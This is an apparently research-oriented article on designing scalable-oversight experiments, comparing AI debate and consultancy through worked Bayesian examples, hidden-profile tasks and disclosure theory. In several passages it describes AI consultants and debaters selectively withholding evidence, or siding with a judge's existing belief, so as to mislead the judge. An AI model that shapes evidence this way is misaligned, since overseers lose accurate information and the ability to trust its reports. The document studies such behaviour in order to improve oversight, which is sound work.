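If both systems saw the same card, the right answer is still 70%. The messages are identical in the two cases, so only someone who knows the signal structure can tell which answer is right.

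Overlap does more damage when the shared evidence is misleading. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks, in which the facts everyone knows favour a wrong option and the facts that reveal the best one are scattered among group members. In the original experiment, *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985), groups of four students chose between three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, B and C had four of each, and the remaining facts were neutral.

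In some groups, every member read everything. In others, each member read only two of A's good points but all four of its bad ones. In one version of the second condition, each member also read all four of B's good points but only one of its bad ones. B therefore looked better to each person, even though the members had every fact in A's favour between them.

Of the 18 fully informed groups, 83% chose A, compared with 18% of the 38 groups whose facts were scattered. Where the facts were arranged in B's favour, discussion strengthened the bias, raising individual support for B from 61% to 75%. The seven groups with scattered facts that chose A all happened to include at least two people who had preferred A from the start.

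A meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012), summarised in *Consilience* (2026), also found that groups spent much more time on facts they had in common, and were less likely than fully informed groups to find the right answer. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, list other causes, including that people have too many facts to remember and tend to recall those that support their first preference.

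AI agents have the same difficulty. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested 15 models on 65 hidden-profile tasks. In one task, four agents decide where people should go in an emergency. All four know that a bridge leads to one town, a tunnel leads to another, and a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to a hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. Neither fact is alarming alone. Two more agents hold facts that together rule out the tunnel, so the right choice is the hill, which people can still reach by road. Across all the tasks, groups of agents were right 30.1% of the time, while a single agent with all the facts was right 80.7%.

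Hidden-profile tasks have a weakness as tests of oversight. Stasser and Titus call candidate A the best only because more of the available facts favoured A, and they say this doesn't make A the correct choice. Such tasks also have no probabilities from which to calculate an ideal posterior.

Suppose four agents are estimating whether a hidden state is red or blue, using cards that are each 70% reliable. All four see the same two blue cards, and each also sees a private red card, so each correctly gives red a probability of 30%. Together, they hold four red cards and two blue ones. Two of the reds cancel out the blues, so the ideal posterior for red is 84%, the same as for two red cards alone.

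A judge who averages the four reports will say 30%. One who treats the reports as independent will multiply the four odds of 3 to 7 together and get about 3%. Combining the agents' conclusions more carefully therefore moves the judge further from the correct answer, 84%. The judge could solve this by asking each agent which cards it holds instead of what it believes.

### What the judge sees and has to work out

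A judge who starts with no signal can only learn from the AI systems. If the judge also has a card, the experimenter can check whether the judge gives it the right weight. For example, if the judge holds a blue card and an AI system must show its own independent red card, the two cancel out and the judge should return to 50%. An answer of 70% for red means the judge ignored the blue card, and 30% means the AI system's card had no effect.

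If the judge can see every card, a protocol can only help with the reasoning. Adding up cards is too easy to test this, but the experimenter can make the reasoning harder by requiring inferences about what other people know. This partly answers the objection that designed signals create a gap in knowledge but not in ability, because reaching the answer may take more steps than the judge can manage even with the same information as the AI system.

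The "dirty faces" puzzle shows how the number of reasoning steps can grow. Several people can see each other's faces but not their own. Someone announces that at least one face is dirty, then repeatedly asks whether anyone knows that their own face is dirty. If only one face is dirty, its owner sees only clean faces and knows at once. If two are dirty, each owner sees one dirty face and waits for the other to speak. When neither does, both realise that their own face must be dirty too. Each additional dirty face adds another round of reasoning about why the others have not spoken.

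*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) reviews experiments in which most people managed no more than two steps of reasoning about what others know. Galanis also ran markets with AI traders under four information structures of increasing difficulty, the hardest being a version of the dirty faces puzzle. The traders pooled information well in the easier structures but not in the hardest. An oversight experiment should therefore begin with a structure that needs at most one step. If the judge passes that but fails a harder one, the researcher will at least know that the judge understood the basic rules.

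### Announcing the structure

Plott and Sunder trained their traders extensively in how the draws and clues worked. The traders first predicted the results of 10 to 20 draws from a bingo cage, with money at stake, until most had learned to pick the most likely state. They then practised with the clue sheets for another eight to ten draws.

Plott and Sunder had fixed the sequence of states in these markets in advance, so the draws were partly for show. They saw no sign that the traders doubted the procedure, but making a real random draw and recording it is safer. If a participant suspects that the experimenter chooses the states, the announced probabilities no longer determine what that participant should believe.

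Hidden-profile studies differ in whether they tell participants that others may have different facts. Stasser and Titus gave all their participants this warning, and their groups still failed. Li and colleagues didn't tell their agents whether the others' information differed, and an agent that assumes everyone has read the same facts has no reason to ask for more. Their result is still useful, since real systems may not know what other systems know, but it doesn't separate failing to realise that information is missing from failing to obtain it. They report that the failures persisted under different prompts, but that structured communication improved results substantially.

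Participants' beliefs about whether the evidence is sufficient may also matter. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, Stasser and Stewart had groups discuss a murder mystery. Some groups believed they had enough evidence to identify the culprit, and others believed they did not. The idea was that a group might search harder for unshared facts if it thought the case could be solved. Telling an AI system that the evidence is sufficient could also change how long it keeps looking, so any such statement should be identical in every protocol being compared.

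### Common design faults

**The answer is guessable from the prior.** Suppose nine boxes in ten are red and the card is 70% reliable. After a "blue" card, the probability of red is

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.27 / 0.34 = 79%

If the hidden state is "red" 90% of the time and the card is only weak evidence, the best verdict is "red" whatever the card says. An ideal reader and a judge who ignores the AI system are then both right 90% of the time, so accuracy cannot distinguish a good protocol from a useless one. The signals need to be strong enough to overturn the prior reasonably often.

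Li and colleagues filtered their tasks to guard against guessing. They had GPT-4.1 write 200 candidates and kept a task only if GPT-4.1 agents were right at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with only their own facts. Only 57 tasks passed. The filter seems to have worked for other models as well, since none of the 15 models averaged more than 22% accuracy before discussion. But even with all the facts, the weakest model was right only 43.5% of the time, so poor communication can't explain all its failures in a group.

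Filtering can also create a new clue. In the card version of the hidden profile, both shared cards are wrong and all four private cards are right in only about 2% of rounds (0.3² × 0.7⁴). If an experimenter used only those rounds, an agent that noticed the pattern could read two shared "blue" cards as proof that the box is red, without hearing from anyone else, and the calculated posterior of 84% would be wrong. It is better to draw the cards at random, keep every round and analyse the misleading ones separately.

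In an earlier 1982 study, Plott and Sunder told some traders the true state, and after a few rounds the markets captured nearly all the gains from trade. Series A used similar payments but split the information between traders, and its markets captured only 47% of those gains. The 1982 markets only had to spread an answer that some traders already knew, which is much easier than working one out from separate clues.

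A debate in which one quotation decides the question tests only whether the judge gets to see that quotation. The same problem can arise when no signal is certain. If one card is 99% reliable and three others are 70% reliable, the probability of red is still 89% when the strong card shows "red" and the other three show "blue". The judge can ignore the weaker cards and still give the best verdict every time. Before running the experiment, the researcher should calculate the posterior from each signal alone and check how often the best verdict changes when the others are added.

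**The model may have memorised the puzzle.** A language model has almost certainly seen the well-known dirty faces puzzle in training, so a correct answer may come from memory rather than from reasoning about what the others know. The AI traders' failures in Galanis's hardest markets are therefore more informative than successes would have been, because familiarity with the puzzle should have helped them. Plott and Sunder's values are also published, so a model that sees 50, 240 and 490 might recognise the experiment and give the textbook price.

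Changing a puzzle's names and numbers makes a model less likely to recognise it, but the model may still recognise the structure. A better check is to change a rule so that the familiar answer becomes wrong. In the dirty-faces puzzle, the experimenter could leave out the announcement that at least one face is dirty. Without it, nobody can work out the state of their own face, however many times the question is repeated. A model that still gives the usual solution is relying on memory.

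## Computing the ideal answer: a worked example

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, which are equally likely to be right. Five independent signals bear on it, and each points to the right answer with probability 0.7. The judge can't see the signals directly. Each AI debater or consultant sees all five and may show the judge at most two, without altering them. Each wants to win, so it shows only signals that favour its own side, and as many of those as the limit allows. The judge knows these rules and which side each debater or consultant has to defend.

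### Pooling all five signals

The ideal posterior depends only on how many of the five signals favour A. Each signal for A multiplies the odds of A by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and each signal for B divides them by the same amount. If *k* signals favour A, then

P(A | all five signals) = 1 / (1 + (3/7)^(2*k* − 5))

With four signals for A and one for B, three for A are left after cancelling, so the odds in favor of A are (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, which is a probability of 0.927. With three for A and two for B, one for A is left, and the probability of A is 0.70.

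To average over all draws, the experimenter also needs the probability of each count. If A is right, the probability of exactly *k* signals for A is the number of ways to choose *k* signals from five, times 0.7^*k* × 0.3^(5 − *k*).

| Signals for A | Chance if A is right | Chance if B is right | Ideal posterior for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1681 | 0.0024 | 0.986 |
| 4 | 0.3602 | 0.0284 | 0.927 |
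| 3 | 0.3087 | 0.1323 | 0.700 |
| 2 | 0.1323 | 0.3087 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.0284 | 0.3602 | 0.073 |
| 0 | 0.0024 | 0.1681 | 0.014 |

A and B are equally likely beforehand, so the posterior for A in each row is the chance if A is right divided by the sum of that row's two chances.

### The naive judge and the ideal reader

Nobody in a debate or consultancy shows the judge all five signals, so what the judge should believe depends on how the judge interprets the missing ones. Two imagined judges serve as benchmarks. The naive judge applies Bayes' rule to the signals shown and ignores that an interested party selected them. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) similarly defines a naive belief as that of someone who thinks the sender disclosed everything it found. The ideal reader sees the same transcript but also works out which signals each side must have held to produce it.

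Suppose four of the five signals favour A. In a debate, A's debater shows two of them and B's debater shows the only signal that favours B. The naive judge cancels B's signal against one of A's and reports 0.70 based on the one that remains. The ideal reader notices that B's debater would have shown a second signal if it had one, so the other four must favour A. The ideal reader therefore reports 0.927, as would someone who had seen all five signals.

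If three of the five signals favour A, each debater shows two. The fifth signal favours A, but the transcript would look the same if it favoured B. The ideal reader can therefore report only 0.50, although the ideal posterior is 0.70. Better reasoning would not help, because the limit of two signals per debater keeps the judge from seeing the fifth.

In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) use a naive judge in their mathematical model of debate. They work in log-odds, where independent signals add up. In the example, each signal has a strength of ln(7/3), or about 0.85. The naive judge's error in log-odds is the total strength of A's unshown signals minus that of B's. With four signals for A, two of A's remain unshown and none of B's, so the judge's log-odds are too low by 1.69.

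In consultancy, the judge sees signals for one side only. If the consultant defends A, there are three possible transcripts:

| Consultant for A shows | How often | Naive judge's probability of A | Ideal reader's probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two signals | 72.1% | 0.845 | 0.673 |
| One signal | 19.4% | 0.700 | 0.073 |
| Nothing | 8.5% | 0.500 | 0.014 |

A consultant can usually find two favourable signals, so showing two is weak evidence. If the consultant shows only one, the other four must favour B. Seeing that one signal raises the naive judge's belief in A from 0.50 to 0.70 but lowers the ideal reader's to 0.073.

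### Which of them resembles a real judge?

People sometimes reason like the ideal reader. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) tested this with a game. Two contestants can see five sticks, each between one and nine inches long. One contestant wants the judge to believe that the average length is above five inches, and the other wants the judge to believe that it is below. Each may reveal one stick.

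The researchers first asked 723 participants which stick a contestant would show, then had them act as judges. About two-thirds expected contestants to show their strongest stick. When these participants saw a weak one, such as a six-inch stick from the contestant arguing for "longer", their average belief in that contestant's claim fell to 34.7 on a scale where 50 is neutral. The other participants averaged 50.1. This pattern is consistent with some judges reading the evidence strategically and others taking it at face value, though the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as attention.

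*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 414 students that was closer to consultancy. A sender saw the color of an urn, red or yellow, and the letters on several balls drawn from it. The sender could show some of the balls to a receiver, and earned more the more strongly the receiver believed the urn was red. One letter appeared on 45% of the balls in red urns and 10% of those in yellow urns. Taken at face value, a ball with that letter implies a probability of 0.45/0.55, or 0.82, that the urn is red.

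When the sender had only one ball to show, receivers' average guess was 0.82, which is the correct answer if the sender always shows it. When the sender had picked the ball from 50, the average fell to 0.64. A naive receiver would have stayed at 0.82. If every sender had shown the best ball, an ideal receiver would have guessed about 0.50, because 50 draws from a yellow urn almost always include at least one such ball. Receivers therefore adjusted for the sender's selection, but not enough. Across the six versions of the experiment, their guesses were on average 5 to 12 percentage points too high. Farina and colleagues show that a mixture of naive and sophisticated receivers would produce this pattern.

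People can easily overlook that evidence has been selected, even when they are told the selection rule. In *What You See Is All There Is* (2020), a computer showed participants every signal that agreed with their first guess but not every signal that contradicted it. A substantial share of participants still relied only on the signals they saw.

AI judges can also make mistakes that neither benchmark describes. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reports that larger language models follow Bayesian posteriors moderately well in simulated trials, but that their conviction probabilities fall sharply when weak evidence follows strong evidence. The order should make no difference when the signals are independent. An experimenter using AI judges should therefore vary the order in which the debaters speak.

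### Averaging over every draw

A protocol can look better than it is on a single draw, so the comparison should cover all draws. Accuracy is the share of rounds in which the judge picks the right answer, and a judge who reports 0.50 picks by coin toss. Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the judge gives to the true answer, so lower is better. A judge who reports 0.70 for A scores 0.357 if A is right and 1.204 if B is right. A judge who always reports 0.50 scores 0.693.

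Take debate with an ideal reader, and suppose A is right. The reader picks A when four or five signals favour it, and tosses a coin when two or three do:

Accuracy = 0.1681 + 0.3602 + (0.3087 + 0.1323) / 2 = 0.749

For log loss, each count's chance is multiplied by the loss it produces. In order, the terms are for five, none, four and one signals for A, and then for the undecided draws:

Log loss = 0.1681 × 0.0144 + 0.0024 × 4.2508 + 0.3602 × 0.0758 + 0.0284 × 2.6177 + 0.4410 × 0.6931 = 0.420

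The results are the same if B is right, because the example is symmetrical. In consultancy, the consultant defends each answer half the time, regardless of which is right. The same method gives the full table:

| Evidence and judge | Accuracy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| All five signals pooled | 0.837 | 0.384 |
| Debate, ideal reader | 0.749 | 0.420 |
| Debate, naive judge | 0.749 | 0.501 |
| Consultancy, ideal reader | 0.749 | 0.513 |
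| Consultancy, naive judge | 0.541 | 0.802 |
| No help | 0.500 | 0.693 |

### Debate's advantage in accuracy comes from naivety

With a naive judge, debate is about 21 percentage points more accurate than consultancy. With an ideal reader, the two protocols are equally accurate.

The ideal reader in consultancy believes a consultant who shows two signals and rejects one who shows fewer. This gives the same verdict as debate whenever one side has four or five signals. When the signals split three to two, the consultant can show two whichever side it defends, so the reader always agrees with it and is right half the time. In debate, the reader guesses at random when the signals split this way, so it is also right half the time.

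The naive judge in consultancy, by contrast, sides with the consultant whenever the consultant shows any signal. Debate corrects this even though the judge is still naive, because the opponent shows the signals that the judge would otherwise not have thought about. The side with more signals never shows fewer than its opponent, so the naive judge still picks the right side in every debate where the ideal reader does.

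In this example, debate beats consultancy in accuracy entirely because of how the judge interprets the consultant, so the result does not show that debate delivers more evidence. Training judges to ask what is missing would remove the difference. Separating the loss due to the protocol from the loss due to the judge takes further steps, which need the judges' actual reports.

### Differences that accuracy does not register

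Debate provides more evidence than consultancy, but this appears only in the log loss. Three rows of the table have the same accuracy, 0.749, but their log losses range from 0.420 to 0.513.

Debate and consultancy are equally accurate for an ideal reader, but debate makes it clearer which verdicts to trust. In 56% of debates, one side shows fewer than two signals, and the reader's verdict is then right 94% of the time. In the other 44%, the reader knows that the evidence shown is evenly balanced. In consultancy, the ideal reader reaches the same 94% accuracy in only 28% of rounds, and in the rest is 67% sure that the consultant is right. Debate would therefore be considerably more useful if doubtful cases could go to an expert.

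The naive judge is underconfident after a debate and overconfident after consultancy. After a debate in which two signals face one, it reaches the correct verdict but reports 0.70 when 0.927 is right. After seeing two signals from a consultant, it reports 0.845 when 0.673 is right.

This overconfidence makes consultancy worse than no help by log loss (0.802 against 0.693), although its accuracy is slightly better than chance. Similarly, in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges who began with mainstream views moved 12.6 points away from the truth on average after consultancy, and 15.3 points towards it after debate.

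Under log loss, a judge who gives the true answer a probability of zero scores infinity, and one such report makes the average infinite. For this reason, *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) in practice uses the Brier score, which is based on squared errors and cannot become infinite. The Brier score would rank the six rows above in the same order. The experimenter can also keep log loss and restrict reports to between 1% and 99%.

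Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that researchers should also measure how much better an AI system does by defending the truth. Their measure is the logarithm of the probability that the judge gives to the system's answer when that answer is true, minus the same quantity when it is false. In the example, the average difference is 1.55 for debate and 1.38 for consultancy with an ideal reader, but only 0.56 and 0.15 with a naive judge. Consultancy with an ideal reader rewards honesty much more than debate with a naive judge, although its log loss is slightly worse. A developer who plans to train systems on the verdicts could reasonably give this measure more weight than log loss.

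### Changing the assumptions

The size of these differences depends heavily on the limit of two signals. The table below gives the log loss for three limits:

| Signals each side may show | Debate, ideal reader | Debate, naive judge | Consultancy, ideal reader | Consultancy, naive judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.588 | 0.638 | 0.637 | 0.738 |
| 2 | 0.420 | 0.501 | 0.513 | 0.802 |
| 3 | 0.384 | 0.402 | 0.414 | 0.825 |

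With a limit of three signals per debater, the ideal reader of a debate can work out how many of the five signals favor each side. The five cannot include three for each side, so one debater always runs out and reveals exactly how many it had. Accuracy in the first three columns rises from 0.583 to 0.749 and then 0.837 as the limit increases. But the accuracy of the naive judge of a consultant stays at 0.541 at every limit, and its log loss gets worse, because every extra signal comes from the same side and adds to the judge's false confidence.

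How the consultant gets its side matters even more, as it did with labelled questions. If the consultant defends whichever answer most of its signals favour, it can always show two signals for that answer. A naive judge, who trusts the consultant, is then right 83.7% of the time, as often as someone with all five signals and more often than any judge of a two-signal debate. The naive judge's confidence of 0.845 is also almost correct. Both results depend entirely on the consultant's good faith.

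The example also assumes that everyone selects evidence as favourably as possible. If a computer instead showed the judge two of the five signals at random, the judge would not need to correct for selection, and any judge who applied Bayes' rule would score 0.700 for accuracy and 0.541 for log loss. Compared with random selection, a self-interested consultant leads a naive judge to score much worse but an ideal reader to score better, because the ideal reader also learns from what the consultant does not show.

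Selection becomes less informative when the sender has too much to choose from. In Farina and colleagues' theory, the sender may show three balls, and the correlation between the urn's colour and an ideal reader's guess is 0.69 when the sender has three balls to choose from, 0.84 with ten, and 0.22 with 50.

An ideal reader must also know how many signals exist. If the transcript shows two signals for A and one for B, the right answer is 0.927 when there are five signals but 0.70 when there are three. A judge who thought both totals equally likely before reading the transcript should report 0.787. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) studies this problem in theory, with a receiver who does not know how much data the sender has. Experimenters can most simply announce the number, then withhold it in a later version if they want to study uncertainty about it.

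Finally, debaters must not be able to alter the signals. If they could invent them, both would claim two every time, and the ideal reader would learn nothing from either. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that when debaters compete through cheap talk, there is always an equilibrium (a set of strategies that nobody gains by changing alone) in which the messages carry no information. This is a worst case, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that other experiments have found informative debates. Theories of disclosure make different assumptions about what can be checked, which are best considered together with a protocol's rules.

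### Computing benchmarks for larger structures

The same calculation works for any signal structure in which the possibilities can be listed:

1. List every combination of hidden state and signals, with its probability.
2. Apply each participant's strategy to find the transcript that the combination produces.
3. For each transcript, add up the probabilities of the combinations that lead to it, separately for each state.
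4. Divide the total for a state by the total for all states. The result is the ideal reader's posterior.

To compute the ideal posterior, the experimenter groups the same list by signals instead of transcripts. For the naive judge's posterior, the experimenter applies Bayes' rule to the visible signals as if they were the only ones.

The example has two states and 32 possible patterns of five signals, or 64 combinations. Because only the number of signals for A matters, these reduce to the 12 chances in the first table. This grouping saves far more work in larger designs. Farina and colleagues used balls each marked with one of four letters, so 50 draws can produce about 10^30 sequences but only 23,426 sets of letter counts, which a computer can list quickly.

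When grouping is impossible, for example because the signals depend on each other in complicated ways, the experimenter can run a simulation. A program repeatedly draws a state and signals at random, applies the strategies and records the transcript. The ideal reader's posterior for A given a transcript is roughly the share of rounds with that transcript in which A was right.

Rare events make this estimate noisy. In 10,000 simulated consultancies, the consultant would show nothing about 850 times, and its side would be right in only about 12 of those. The estimate could easily come out at 1% or 2% when the true figure is 1.4%, and log loss is sensitive to such differences. If the ideal posterior is easy to calculate, it is better to record the posterior in each round instead of the true state, then average it over rounds with the same transcript. Here, every round in which the consultant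 shows nothing would give exactly 0.014.

Strategies are harder to specify than signals. In the example, the signals a debater should show are obvious, but in a larger structure the best choice may depend on what the opponent has already revealed. Irving and colleagues faced this problem in an early experiment, where two debaters took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge trained on randomly chosen pixels. They used a program that searched for good moves by playing out each position 10,000 times.

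Their judge was naive in the sense used here, because it had not been trained on pixels chosen to mislead it. It identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels. When the debaters chose the six pixels, it was right 88.9% of the time, but it only had to choose between two digits instead of ten. When it still had to choose among all ten, it was right 74.4% of the time, which is a fairer measure of the improvement.

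Real participants may not play the best strategy either, so the ideal reader has to know what they do. In Farina and colleagues' experiment, only 56% of senders chose the most favourable evidence in at least four-fifths of the later rounds. A minority showed unfavourable balls when the urn was yellow, apparently because they did not want to mislead anyone. An ideal reader who assumed every sender was purely self-interested would have been too sceptical.

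Farina and colleagues therefore estimated the posteriors from the data. For each message in each version of the experiment, they calculated how often the urn was red when a sender sent it. An oversight experiment could do the same with the debaters' transcripts, after recording which signals each side showed. Researchers would first need to code free text into categories, because otherwise almost every transcript would be unique.

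The method needs many transcripts of each kind. In one version of the urn experiment, only 39 of 540 messages were empty, and a proportion estimated from 39 cases can have a standard error of up to eight percentage points. Scoring the ideal reader on the same rounds used to estimate the posteriors would also make it look better than it is, so the experimenter should use separate rounds for the two steps.

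## Setting the rules for debate and consultancy

The worked example relied on several rules without discussion. Debaters could hide signals but not alter them. Each had to defend an assigned side and could show at most two signals, and nobody could question a debater or check a claim. Changing any of these rules can affect how much the judge learns, even if the signals stay the same.

### Messages that nobody can check

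The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the basic model of cheap talk in 1982. An adviser sees a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and sends a message to a listener, who then picks a number. The listener wants to pick the true number, but the adviser wants the pick to be higher by a fixed amount, the bias *b*. There is no penalty for lying, and the listener knows the bias.

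Suppose *b* is 0.12, meaning the adviser wants the listener to pick a number 0.12 above the true one. If the listener would believe the report, the adviser has a reason to add 0.12 rather than report the number accurately. But a listener who expects this will subtract 0.12, and the adviser will then want to add 0.24.

Vague messages can still be credible. In a simple case, the adviser says only whether the number is below or above some boundary, and the listener picks the middle of that interval. Neither has a reason to deviate if an adviser who sees a number exactly on the boundary is indifferent between the two messages. This happens when each interval is 4*b* longer than the one below it. With *b* = 0.12, the intervals run from 0 to 0.26 and from 0.26 to 1, and the listener picks 0.13 or 0.63. An adviser who sees 0.26 wants a pick of 0.38, which is equally far from both picks.

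Three intervals would not fit, because even if the lowest had no length, the other two would add up to 1.44. Seven intervals fit when the bias is 0.01, but only one fits when it is 0.25 or more, so the message then conveys no information.

A consultant who must defend answer A has a more extreme conflict with the judge than any of these advisers. The consultant would send the same message whatever the evidence, as would debaters who can invent signals, so the judge should ignore the message.

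Language models don't behave this way. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, gave eight models the adviser's role and collected 39,569 responses. The models usually stated the true number plus the bias, so with a bias of 0.12 they would report 0.50 as 0.62. On a scale from 0 (no information) to 1 (full information), their messages scored 0.82 at this bias, while the most informative strategy in Crawford and Sobel's theory scores 0.18. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. Reasoning models could use the vague strategy when the prompt told them how many intervals the theory predicts, but they did not use it unprompted.

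A listener who knows the bias can subtract 0.12 and recover the true number, but a naive listener will be 0.12 too high every time. An experimenter who used these models as consultants might conclude that cheap talk works well, even though the result depends on behavior that further training could remove. This is another reason to estimate the ideal reader's posterior from actual messages, and to report the theoretical prediction beside it as a warning of what more strategic models might do.

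Free text also needs careful scoring. Hasani Balyani and colleagues found that their software read "Interval 7" as the number 7. In one condition, GPT-5.5 stated the exact seven-interval strategy in 80% of its messages, but the software reported that the model distinguished only two intervals.

### Assigned and chosen sides

A consultant who is assigned a side has a reason to mislead whenever the signals favour the other answer. In a debate, assigning opposite sides also guarantees that one debater argues for the right answer.

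If a consultant chooses its side and earns a reward whenever the judge agrees, it has no reason to prefer either the true answer or a false one. The easiest way to earn the reward may be to pick whatever the judge already believes. An experimenter can test for this by giving the judge a private card and showing it to the consultant. If the card points to B but four of the consultant's five signals point to A, the consultant's choice will show whether it is following the evidence or the judge.

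### Evidence that can be withheld but not altered

Theory predicts almost the opposite result for verifiable messages as for cheap talk. In slides for an experiment on communication, Frechette (2017) contrasts two extremes, in which cheap talk transmits no information and disclosure transmits all of it.

The argument for full disclosure goes back to work by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom in 1981. Suppose a consultant wants the judge to believe that a score is high, and can either show a certificate of the score or keep quiet. The score is from 1 to 4, all equally likely. If no consultant showed the certificate, the judge would estimate 2.5, so consultants with a 3 or a 4 gain by showing theirs. The judge then takes silence to mean a 1 or a 2 and estimates 1.5, so a consultant with a 2 will show the certificate too. Only a consultant with a 1 has no reason to show it, so the judge can infer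 the score from the silence.

This no longer holds if the judge doesn't know whether the consultant has a certificate. If half of consultants have none, those with a 1 or a 2 can stay silent and be mistaken for consultants without a certificate, and the judge's best estimate after silence is about 2.2. Fluet and Lanzi (2026) build their model around this kind of uncertainty in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*.

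Full disclosure by a single consultant also requires a sceptical judge. Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1986 that competition can make scepticism unnecessary. Even an unsophisticated decision maker will reach a fully informed decision if the competing parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, as Boudreau and McCubbins (2008) summarise the result in *Nothing But the Truth*. If a naive judge is about to settle on a belief too favourable to A, B's debater gains by showing whatever evidence corrects it, and A's debater does the same if the belief is too favourable to B. The process stops only when the judge's belief matches the full evidence.

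The debaters must have the missing evidence and be able to show it. In the five-signal example, the two-signal limit prevented full disclosure. Without a limit, even a naive judge would see all five signals in a debate, and a sceptical judge could infer all five from a consultant. An unlimited version is therefore worth running first. If judges still fall well short of the ideal posterior, the participants are probably misunderstanding the rules or misusing the evidence, and testing more complicated rules is of little use until that is fixed.

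### Partisan debaters or a neutral investigator

A judge could also investigate alone, without debaters. Legal scholars call this an inquisitorial procedure, and call a contest between interested parties adversarial. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, argues that the adversarial procedure is better, even when the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties, because the arbitrator can place the burden of proof where it is most useful.

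In a simplified example, answers A and B are equally likely to be right. A's debater knows the truth 80% of the time and B's debater 40%, and a debater who knows that its own side is right can prove it. If A is right, the judge hears no proof 20% of the time. If B is right, the judge hears none 60% of the time. When there is no proof, B is therefore three times as likely as A to be right. A judge who accepts any proof and otherwise rules for B is right in 90% of all rounds. A neutral investigator would be right in only 80% if it found the truth 60% of the time, the average for the two debaters, and guessed the rest of the time.

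In this example, the advantage comes entirely from the judge knowing that A's debater is better informed. If both debaters knew the truth 60% of the time, the judge could infer nothing from silence, and the two procedures would be equally accurate. An experimenter should therefore tell the judge how often each side will have decisive evidence, and work out in advance which verdict silence supports.

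Other models are less favourable to partisan evidence. In *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000), an adversarial court compares the most favourable evidence from each side, while a neutral investigator takes the average of a sample. The parties know more, but the investigator is unbiased, and neither procedure is always better. The difference matters when signals vary in strength, because a debate will always include an unusually strong but misleading signal that a small random sample may miss.

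Block, Parker, Vyborna and Dusek (2000) found in a laboratory comparison that the judge-led procedure did better when information was private and the party-led procedure did better when it was correlated. This makes sense if a party needs some idea of what its opponent is hiding to press for it. Most debate experiments give both debaters the same material, which may favour debate. An experimenter could test this by giving some signals to only one debater and comparing the results with rounds in which both see everything.

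### How partisans change the balance of evidence

In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) asked 104 first-year law students to act as attorneys in a case about self-defence. The students spent points to buy facts, each costing more than the last, and then chose which to pass on to the judge. Half were told to win for a client and half to help the judge reach a fair decision. The researchers also varied the strength of the evidence, so that 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts a student bought favoured that student's side.

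When the facts split 25–75, pairs who were trying to help the judge passed on roughly the same split. Pairs of partisan attorneys passed on about 36–64, which made the weaker case look stronger than it was. When the facts were evenly balanced, the partisan pairs passed on a nearly even split.

This distortion seems to come more from how many facts each side bought than from which ones it showed. Partisans facing a partisan opponent bought an average of 27.5 facts when only a quarter were favourable, but 17.0 when three-quarters were. That gives the weaker side about 6.9 favourable facts and the stronger side about 12.8. If each side shows only those, 35% of what the judge sees will favour the weaker side, almost exactly what Lind and colleagues found. If both sides had bought the same number of facts, the judge would still have seen a 25–75 split even if each side had hidden every unfavourable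 fact.

Lind and colleagues suggest that the distortion could protect against an unrepresentative first sample of facts. But a judge who applies Bayes' rule already allows for a small sample. The study also did not measure whether verdicts improved, and it had only five to ten pairs in each condition.

The simplest approach in an oversight experiment is to give each debater a fixed set of signals. If debaters can search for evidence, the experimenter should record how much each one found, since the judge may otherwise mistake a determined search for a strong case. Varying how evenly the evidence is split between the two sides is useful either way, because a protocol that works when the split is even may still make a four-to-one case look close.

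### Length limits and the meaning of a reply

A limit on length does less damage if the rules make a debater's choice of evidence informative. *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) studies a case very similar to the five-signal example. Each of five facts favours one of two debaters, and the debater with at least three should win. Debaters can show only facts that favour them, and the listener hears only two facts in total.

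The researchers looked for the rule that gives the wrong verdict in the fewest of the 32 possible patterns. If only one debater speaks and wins by showing any two favourable facts, there are ten mistakes. The listener can do better by dividing the facts into two groups, 1–3 and 4–5, and demanding two facts from the same group. Anyone with three favourable facts must have two in the same group, so only four mistakes remain. If both debaters speak at once and show one fact each, the best rule makes five mistakes. If they take turns, the best rule makes three:

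| Debater 1 shows fact | Debater 2 wins by replying with fact |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

Under this rule, debater 1 can safely open with fact 1 only if fact 2 is also favourable, because otherwise debater 2 will reply with fact 2. If debater 2 doesn't, the listener can infer that fact 2 favours debater 1, even though nobody has shown it. The strength of a reply therefore depends on which fact it answers. Fact 3 is no use against fact 1, although all five facts are equally important and independent.

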